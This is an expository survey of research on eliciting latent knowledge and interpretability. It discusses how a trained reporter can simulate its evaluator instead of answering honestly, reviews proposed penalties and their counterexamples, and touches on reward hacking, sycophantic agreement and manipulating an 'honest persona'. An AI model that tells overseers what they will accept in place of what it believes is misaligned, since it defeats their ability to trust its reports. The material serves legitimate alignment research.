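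Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but they levelled off after about four functions. A network that computes many functions may have fewer alternative explanations, though these results don't show that the ambiguity ever goes away.

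These counts overstate the problem for a translator. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Someone who asks about the diamond doesn't care which units hold the answer. The ambiguity matters when two explanations give different answers to the question. In the XOR network, a unit may represent "*p* or *q*" under one explanation and something else under another.

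They also point out that people who only want to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. This is reasonable for many purposes, but the SmartVault's operators need to know both what the camera will show and whether the diamond is there.

### Preferring simpler maps

The obvious remedy is to limit how complicated the map can be. This rules out the theorem's giant lookup tables, but it assumes that the network stores what we are looking for in a simple form. That assumption fits the finding that simpler maps suffice as training proceeds.

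Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. A more powerful map usually gets a better score, either because it finds information that a simple map misses or because it does more of the computation itself. We can't tell which from the score alone. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

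A limit on complexity removes many bad translations but still leaves more than one. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, several explanations tied for smallest. They also ask whether it would make sense to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

### Assuming that the encoding is linear

A stricter limit allows only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent each concept as a direction, or a small set of directions, in their activity. If the assumption holds, the theorem's construction no longer works.

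Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained to follow known algorithms. The task was to compute "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", where each letter stands for a comparison between two items. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and then checks whether either is true. The other computes *b* and "*a* or *c*", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained one network to follow the first algorithm and another to follow the second. With linear maps, the right algorithm matched each network perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, the right and wrong algorithms matched almost equally well.

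This is encouraging, but the experiment favoured linear maps because the training had put each variable directly into particular units, where a simple map was bound to find it. A network that learns its own representations may not arrange them so simply. Researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral, and Sutter and colleagues cite several other concepts that linear maps miss.

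Even when the encoding really is linear, the translation may not be unique. Suppose a network's activity is *z* = *Gc*, where *c* is a list of independent concepts that each follow the same bell curve, and *G* is a fixed table of weights. The distribution of the activity then depends only on *GG*ᵀ, which means *G* multiplied by its mirror image. If we rotate the concepts by any rotation *R*, we get

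$$(GR)(GR)^{\top}=GRR^{\top}G^{\top}=GG^{\top}.$$

The rotated concepts therefore explain the activity exactly as well as the original ones. If the original two were "size" and "brightness", the rotated two might be "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness".

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask which assumptions rule out such alternatives. They focus on methods like sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Two runs of the same method on the same data can produce quite different lists if they start from different random numbers.

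In one of their examples, restated in terms of the vault, suppose a unit is on half the time. In the first explanation, the diamond is present three quarters of the time, and the unit is on in two thirds of those cases and never otherwise. In the second, the diamond is present half the time, and the unit is on exactly when it is. Both explanations match how often the unit is on. But when the unit is off, the diamond has a 50% chance of being there under the first explanation and no chance under the second.

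They prove that such cases can't arise if every explanation we consider makes the activity a one-to-one function of the concepts, possibly with the same kind of random noise added. Explanations that fit the activity can then differ only in how they recode the concepts, as in the rotation above. To rule out the recodings too, we need assumptions about how the concepts are distributed. For example, if the concepts are independent and don't follow bell curves, and the encoding is linear, we can recover them up to their order and scale. Linearity alone isn't enough, and nobody knows whether the concepts in a real network satisfy the further assumptions. Interventions could also help, since these results use only naturally occurring activity.

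Comparing two networks can be easier than translating either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how either one works. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's.

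They tried this on a task where they had written the algorithms themselves. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 between sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. All these networks gave nearly the same answers, so their outputs would hardly have revealed this difference. The method could help rule out a proposed translation if we had a second network known to work in the proposed way. But it depends on linear resemblance, and even if two networks work alike, we may still face the same choice of translations.

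### Properties that are easier to mean

Philosophers have looked for what prevents "diamond" from meaning cameras. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis wrote that we know in advance that an argument like Putnam's goes wrong somewhere, and that the challenge is to find out where. He answered that some properties are more eligible to be meant than others. The things we call diamonds really are alike, whereas "a diamond before noon or a camera after noon" groups things that have little in common. On this view, our words refer to whatever makes most of what we say true, with a preference for eligible properties.

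Training a map with a penalty for complexity has the same structure, since it rewards both fit with the evidence and simplicity. But Lewis thought the world determines which properties are eligible, whereas researchers choose the penalty. They would need a way to tell which patterns in a network correspond to eligible properties, and Lewis's theory doesn't provide one.

The theory also assumes that such objective differences exist, which some philosophers deny. Even if these differences exist, eligibility comes in degrees, so it can rule out the strangest translations without deciding between "the diamond is there" and "a diamond is visible there", which are both fairly natural. Schwarz argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that the theory is unattractive and was never Lewis's considered view.

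### How a representation came about

Another reply is that words get their reference from their history. Astronomers gave Neptune its name in 1846, and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. The name refers to that planet because of this chain, even if some speakers know almost nothing about the planet. Putnam answered such replies by saying that "cause" is a word too, so we can reinterpret it along with the rest. But if causes fix reference, they do so whether or not anyone describes them correctly.

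Researchers can apply this idea to a network by saving copies of it throughout training. They can look for when a pattern first appears, see which examples produced it, and follow it from copy to copy. This might be easier than interpreting the finished network, because the network may be simpler early in training. In the task "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps to the first algorithm improved in the last two layers early in training and then got worse, while non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that the network may have first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a more complicated one. If so, someone who had found the variables early could have followed them through the change.

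A pattern's training history helps show what it represents only if the pattern keeps its meaning as the network changes and its origin was unambiguous. Suppose a pattern first appears while the predictor is learning from videos in which a diamond is always both present and visible. Its history links it equally to the diamond being present and to the diamond being visible, so we can't use that history to determine which one it represents. Videos of thefts and fakes would separate the two, but only if the training data contained them and the researchers knew which videos they were.

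### Answering only when the translations agree

None of these restrictions guarantees a unique translation, but a translator might not need one. It could use every map that passes the tests, answer only when they all give the same result, and otherwise report "cannot tell". If the maps differ on rotations of size and brightness but give the same result for the diamond, the operators still get the answer they care about.

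This works only if we restrict the maps. Otherwise, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues gives us one map that tracks the diamond and another that tracks its appearance on camera, so the translator would have to answer "cannot tell" whenever the two differ, which is when the operators most need an answer. Restricting the maps lets the translator answer more often, but if the restriction excludes the right map, the remaining ones may all agree on a wrong answer.

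## Why feedback on answers cannot guarantee an honest reporter

Developers could train the reporter on its answers instead of looking for the right map. They would ask it questions they can answer themselves, reward it when it is right, and hope that it stays right on questions they can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that such training can't guarantee an honest reporter, even if the developers never reward a wrong answer.

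### A weather reporter as a diagram

Causal influence diagrams can describe the problem. They are Bayes nets in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides.

In the main example, an AI system answers questions about a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, so the causal diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each measurement. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the system's answer. No arrow runs directly from sunshine to the answer, because no instrument records sunshine and the system can only infer it.

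The developers see the same report, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward either. They can reward the system for giving the temperature in the report, but not for being right about the sun. Sunshine is therefore latent for them. A variable can also be latent for people who have the data but can't work out the variable's value from them. For example, a drone's operators may receive everything its laser scanner records and still be unable to tell how far away a wall is, while the drone's software can.

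Friedl and colleagues represent a change of conditions as a change in the diagram's probabilities. For example, temperatures might average 10°C in the training reports and 20°C in reports from a hotter country. An agent is a rule that gives a way of answering for each set of conditions. It is robustly capable if each way of answering earns the highest possible expected reward under its conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, and the developers check answers about wind against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that has information about the jam stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

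A training strategy has three parts: a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The developers want the trained agent to be robustly capable and to answer honestly, including about sunshine.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

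An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues therefore use two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's own model of it. If the agent observes *o* and answers that *Y* has the value *y*, the answer is honest when

$$\Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

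If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, some of the referee's honest calls will be false. A referee whose linesmen are always right will also sometimes make an honest call that is false if the referee wrongly believes someone has bribed them.

An honest answer in this sense is a faithful answer reduced to a single best guess, which loses information. For example, if the direct translator and the human simulator give the diamond different chances of being safe, both below one half, they both answer "not safe" and this definition doesn't distinguish between them.

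Honest and truthful answers coincide for sufficiently capable agents under certain conditions, mainly that the agent's observations settle the answer, so that an agent with a perfect model would be certain of it. Let δ be the largest expected reward the agent ever loses by answering suboptimally. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the true ones by at most *C*δ, for some constant *C*. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ, and once this exceeds one half, the true value is its best guess. If *C* were 20, any δ below 0.025 would suffice.

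The main condition is so strict that the referee with 99% accurate linesmen doesn't meet it, and neither does the weather reporter if a warm, dry day can be cloudy. The theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect the reward only directly, not by changing the world, so it doesn't cover a thief who waits for the translator's prediction before deciding what to do.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the observations don't settle the question. A referee who earns a bonus for every call that the video replay confirms does best by calling what seems most likely. If developers could check every answer forever, they could keep honesty the most rewarded policy, but they need a reporter for the questions they can't check.

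### Four programs and an engineer

Friedl and colleagues also consider a reporter that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the programs below are meant to work on any list of one or more numbers in increasing order.

| Program | Correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest reporter | Simulator of the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the largest number by taking the last one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
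| Finds the largest number by taking the first one | no | no | no | no |
| Adds up the list but skips the last number | no | no | no | no |
| Finds a number by repeatedly halving the list, but fails on lists of over a billion numbers because a sum becomes too large to store | no | yes | no | yes |

If all four programs are in the training data, the simulator agrees with the engineer on all four and the honest reporter agrees on only three, so training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given the information available to the reporter, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. When the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every robustly capable reporter is a simulator of the evaluator. They call such a reporter an evaluation simulator instead of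 a human simulator because the evaluator could be another program.

Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If the engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the true answer is still the most likely verdict for each program, so honest answers still score highest. But if the engineer misses every error of the kind in the fourth program, a reporter scores higher by calling such programs correct. This is dishonest only if the reporter recognizes the errors, because a reporter that also missed them would give the same wrong answer honestly.

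Suppose the developers train only on programs like the first three, which the engineer always judges correctly. The honest reporter and the simulator both get full marks. They differ only on the fourth program, which appears after training.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

The proof begins with a lemma about goals in general, not just honesty. Training conditions are ambiguous between two goals if, under all those conditions, exactly the same ways of answering are best for both. An agent that pursues the second goal with full competence everywhere will then also give the best answers for the first goal during training. A training strategy that can return any agent with the best possible answers in training can therefore return this one, even if the agent does very badly at the first goal under other conditions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

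A reporter could have the goal of giving the true answer or the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals require the same answers as long as the evaluator is right. If the evaluator would be wrong under some condition outside the training data, the goals require different answers there. So a training strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce a reporter that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training.

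"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the strategy may return any agent that does as well as possible under the training conditions. The conclusion is therefore close to the premise, and the theorem adds only that the simulator is one of those agents. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator, and it is consistent with a strategy that returns an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000. It also doesn't rule out honest reporters, since the honest reporter gets a perfect score in training too.

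Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The result requires the strategy to be indifferent between agents that behave identically in training, and a real training algorithm may favour one of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, and describes experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. If developers knew that the tendency to learn simpler functions always favoured the honest reporter, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. But the tendency could also favour the simulator, if predicting the evaluator is simpler than reporting honestly.

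The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This assumption makes the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so the negative result is no less worrying. But the definition of honesty depends on the assumption, because if a question concerns a variable that the agent's model lacks, the agent has no most likely value to report.

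Economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they privately know don't solve this problem. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the bidders already want the object and the winner receives it. Developers, by contrast, have to shape what the agent pursues, so that it stays honest when no reward depends on its answer.

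Training based on the agent's internal states as well as its behaviour can avoid the theorem's assumptions. Improving the evaluator can also avoid them, but only if the improved evaluator would make no mistakes outside the training data.

Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by trying to improve the labels. They imagined a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, while an observer checks only three others. A reporter that simulated the observer would get this case wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would check all hundred weaknesses and match the operator's label. That reporter would still fail when a plan depended on physics that no person understood.

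AI assistants could teach people the missing physics so that they could label more cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues thought this might take far more computation than training the predictor, because the predictor doesn't have to learn in a way that people can follow. If computation were limited, the people labelling the data would still not understand some of what the predictor represents. A reporter that reasoned with everything they had learned, and nothing else, would again match all their labels.

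### Penalising the simulator

If right answers can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, the way each one computes its answers might. Christiano and colleagues considered adding penalties to the training score that would fall more heavily on the simulator. They counted a penalty as a failure if they could describe a plausible case, however unlikely, in which training would still favor the simulator.

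The simplest proposal was to penalise complex reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a way to reason with it, whereas the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. However, the simulator's size stays fixed as the predictor grows, because it depends on the human model, while the translator's rules may become longer. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify. The translator might take ten thousand for a small predictor and ten million for a large one, in which case the penalty would favour the simulator. This could happen if the predictor tracked fields instead of solid objects and the reporter had to say how many people were in the room. Training a separate reporter for each question makes the translator smaller, but its size still has no clear limit.

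A penalty on computation time assumes that the simulator must reason through the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them for each answer. If the training questions require only easy reasoning in the human model, the simulator is faster.

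Developers could include harder questions, but some are too hard for both reporters. For example, neither could decrypt a message that the predictor couldn't. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage, but they did not resolve whether it would.

Another proposal is to penalize a reporter based on how late in the predictor's computation it gets its information. The predictor computes what happens before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the predicted footage must read from the end of the computation. The penalty counts all the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the computation itself without penalty.

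Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait to see whether the picture tears, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

In the counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, a viewer is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty encourages a reporter to learn it.

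Two further proposals compare a reporter's answers across different predictors or different inputs. The first would penalise reporters that work with many predictors, because a simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, while a translator is specific to one predictor and should produce nonsense with most others. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and answering nonsensically if not. The check can be simple if the predictor is easy to describe, as a model built from a few physical laws might be, even if it has an enormous number of variables.

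Comparing answers on similar inputs might expose a simulator that reports tampering when it is visible but denies it in an almost identical case where it is hidden. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could learn to give dishonest answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. They didn't prove this, and they thought some check might make such answers much harder to compute than honest ones.

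The impossibility theorem doesn't cover a penalty that separates the two reporters, because training then scores them differently. The counterexamples show only that none of these penalties works for every possible predictor. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Extending a safe reporter step by step

A 2022 argument was meant to show that a weaker goal is also unattainable. The goal is a reporter that answers only yes or no and never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. The developers train it on a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. To be useful, it must correctly answer yes to at least one case outside that set.

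Suppose an automatic method always finds such a reporter for any easy set, provided the predictor computes something close enough to the answer. The easy set might contain plans that use one of the vault's actuators, and the reporter then answers yes to some plan that uses two. Because its yes answers are always correct, the developers can add this plan to the easy set with a correct label, train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat. If the developers can always find suitable predictors, the process continues as long as any case whose true answer is yes remains outside the easy set.

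It would follow that a small set of easy examples contains enough information to answer every case, however strange. The argument's proposers found this implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases often depends on what people value. Imagine a procedure that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. The same change would do no harm to a diamond. A reporter that correctly extended both "healthy" and "diamond" would have learned something about human purposes from examples that contained no mention of them. The proposers concluded that no automatic method could both provide the safety guarantee and generalise.

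Critics pointed out several gaps, including that endless improvement doesn't have to reach every case. Each new reporter might add only the easy plans with one more pause at the end, so the set of plans it could handle would grow forever without including any plan that used two actuators. The proposers accepted that they would need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each time.

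The argument also depends on the reporter being right every time it answers yes. If each round had a one in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 5,000 rounds would be over 99%. Training several reporters and accepting only the answers they agree on might not help, because reporters trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Another objection was that the reporter's labels add no information to the original data. The proposers agreed, but replied that repeated training might only be a slow way to extract the information already in the first examples. Nobody had shown how much information those examples contained.

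One can also consider only cases with a clear answer. A planner can then choose only plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe, and the reporter doesn't have to classify what remains of a diamond after a bizarre transformation. A perfect reporter for these cases would be less surprising, because it might need little information about human values.

The most damaging objection resembles the proof by Friedl and colleagues. Two possible worlds could have the same labels for all the easy cases but different answers to one hard case. A reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to answer no to that case in both worlds. The proposers replied that the same reasoning would make ordinary learning impossible, yet programs learn to tell cats from dogs. But the 2022 argument is about reporters that are guaranteed never to be wrong, and those programs succeed without that guarantee.

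The proposers said they had no formal proof of impossibility and hadn't shown that their process would converge. The argument doesn't rule out a safe reporter that generalises somewhat and then stops. It does show that a reporter that is always safe and can always be extended is a lot to promise.

### Training experiments in 2026

The theorem does not establish how often training on feedback produces honest answers in practice. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to have an alternate "honest persona" that reviews the main model's conduct. Most of the paper's numerical results come from one test model built by Anthropic and concern reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict, so people who read only the verdicts would miss some of what it had correctly described. Users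 could also manipulate the persona into misbehaving by targeting it directly, though simple precautions made this harder.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the evaluator's flaws in place and adds a label to each training prompt that describes the evaluator, such as how easily a user's claims sway it. After training, the developers use a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned to match its answers to whatever evaluator the label describes.

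In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| wrong | *s* | 1 |

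Because *s* averages 1, a model that couldn't see the label would earn the same on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. Models trained without labels called 47.9% of wrong answers correct, about the same as the original model's 47.4%. Models trained with accurate labels, and then told that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, called only 21.6% of wrong answers correct. Their overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so it didn't come from the extra text in the prompt.

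Results varied widely between runs. In six of the nine runs with accurate labels, the model learned to use them, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users. The task was also easier than the one in the impossibility theorem. Half the training labels described evaluators with *s* below 1, who already rewarded correcting a wrong answer more than agreeing with it. The model had to extend this pattern to a stricter evaluator, but it didn't have to learn honesty from feedback that never favoured it. The rewards also depended on the true sums, so the evaluator had access to everything the model had to report.

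The other experiment trained a model on political writing from four slanted viewpoints, each labeled, and then asked it to write from an unbiased viewpoint. The model treated opposing sides consistently in 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before this training. The labels undid part of the damage from the biased data. Even this comparison is approximate, because the grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts.

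*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* argues that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback, and that the method only has to improve on ordinary training to be useful. It also describes one way the method could fail. Suppose developers train a reporter with labels for weak and strong human evaluators, then give it a label for an evaluator who sees everything. The reporter might answer as such an evaluator would, which would require it to use everything it knows. Or it might treat the label as a clue to which of the developers' real evaluators will check its work, and answer as that person would. Reporters of both kinds could give the same answers throughout training, so the developers couldn't tell from the rewards alone which kind they had.

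## When the model has a concept that people lack

In their impossibility proof, Friedl and colleagues assumed that an agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. When the variables differ, there is an ontology mismatch. Even an honest reporter that can read the whole network then has difficulty, because people may have no concept for what it should report.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens to an AI system's goal when the system replaces its model of the world. Suppose programmers tell a system to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. The system then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. The goal no longer has a definite meaning, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. To recover the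 goal, the system needs a map from the new model's states to the old model's states. A translator needs the same kind of map, from the model's states to states that people recognise.

### Fitting five squares into four

De Blanc's example is a corridor in which an agent can step left or right, and a sensor shows whether the agent is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor has four squares in one model and five in the other. We can treat the four-square model as a person's and the five-square model as the AI's.

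If the map sends each of the AI's five squares to just one of the person's four, at least two of the five must go to the same square. Suppose the AI's squares 2 and 3 both go to the person's square 2. Two steps to the right will reach the end from the AI's square 3 but not from its square 2. If the two are equally likely, a person told only "square 2" can do no better than guess whether two steps will reach the end, although the AI's model gives a certain answer.

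De Blanc allowed the map to give probabilities instead, and looked for a pair of maps, φ from the AI's model to the person's and φ⁻¹ back again (not always an exact inverse). Let *T*₁ be the table of what a step does in the AI's model, and *T*₀ the table for the same step in the person's. Good maps should make

$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0\,\phi\;\approx\;T_1,$$

so that translating a state into the person's model, taking the step there and translating back gives nearly the same prediction as the AI's own model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the maps should also preserve what the sensor will show. De Blanc ran a search ten times and kept the best pair. The last two columns below add the number of steps to the right end, counted in each model.

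| AI's square | Person's square | Chance of returning to the same square after a round trip | Steps left, AI's model | Steps left, person's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0.276 | 2 | 2 or 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc says the round trip nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the two ends, but the middle square comes back as one of its neighbours more than 70% of the time.

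How much the loss matters depends on the question. In the example, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, and the map preserves that goal perfectly. But a person who uses the four-square model to count the remaining steps gets a wrong answer from squares 1 and 2.

The translator could avoid losing information by saying, "The corridor has five squares, and the agent is in the third." The person knows what a square is and can add one to their model. Information was lost only because we required every answer to name a state in the person's existing model. De Blanc's method also needs both models written out in full, which nobody can do for a person, and he says it is too slow for large models.

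### The case for new words

Adding a square is easy because the person already has the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that AI models have many concepts that people don't, and that researchers should make new words for them. They suspect that even concepts that look shared would differ on closer inspection. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label the concept separately, perhaps as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has found.

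A new word also has to have a useful level of detail. "Doomscroll" caught on because it names something common and specific. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but argue that the descriptions would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than their title. It implies that existing words are slow to think and talk with, not that they leave anything out, and a long definition is still a translation. They also accept that naming a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

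Another objection is that the gap between models' concepts and ours will close by itself as models improve. The reply is that systems that outperform people will probably widen it, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what those systems do.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of adding words to a language model. A model stores each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new list to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained it on 2,100 examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each example paired a request ending in "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, with a reply that had a chosen property, such as being a single sentence.

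They did this for seven properties and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual replies towards the training replies. On average the words closed 92% of the gap, but the word for long replies closed only 36%.

The researchers also asked the model what the words meant, although it had seen no descriptions of them. It described the deliberately wrong answers it had learned to give as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such descriptions by putting them into requests in place of the words and measuring whether the replies changed in the same way. Descriptions that a stronger model compiled from the answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the description of a word that made the model use "like" very often closed only 32%. Single-word synonyms did much worse, with the first one the model offered closing 25% on average.

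Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence replies. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. A person would not guess why "lack" has this effect. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

The "lack" example shows a flaw in using this test to check translation. The test measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour, which it can do even if it tells a person nothing. If developers trained a translator to pass the test, it might produce reports that only other models could use.

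Most of the properties were also ones that people already have words for. The closest to an alien concept was the property of being a reply that a stronger Gemini model gave a higher probability than a reference reply. When the request used a new word for this property, 67% of Gemma's replies had it, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. Gemma could also combine the word with new words for "short" and "containing more numbers". It scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, averaging success on all three properties. So a model can learn a word for a property that another model defines, but this doesn't show whether a person can.

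*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing the person directly, by showing them new examples and asking how the machine would classify each one. It gives "superhuman chess concept 37" as an example of what one might test this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) favours a similar standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who called a learning program ultra-strong if its explanations make people measurably better at the task than studying the data alone would.

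### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

AlphaZero uses a network to guide a search through continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had explored and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity that involved as few units as possible and along which the chosen continuation scored higher at each step. Such a direction might represent what that continuation was meant to achieve. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves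 as best.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be novel: patterns from AlphaZero's games had to reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Passing the novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but someone may still have thought of it.

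Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
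| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where "correct" means matching AlphaZero's choice. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results can't give a standard error much below 0.3. If the changes were as evenly spread as those results allow, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error. A cruder test ignores the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts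 that changed would rise about 5% of the time. This is some evidence that the players improved, but not strong evidence.

It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions to 12 or 16 puzzles might simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

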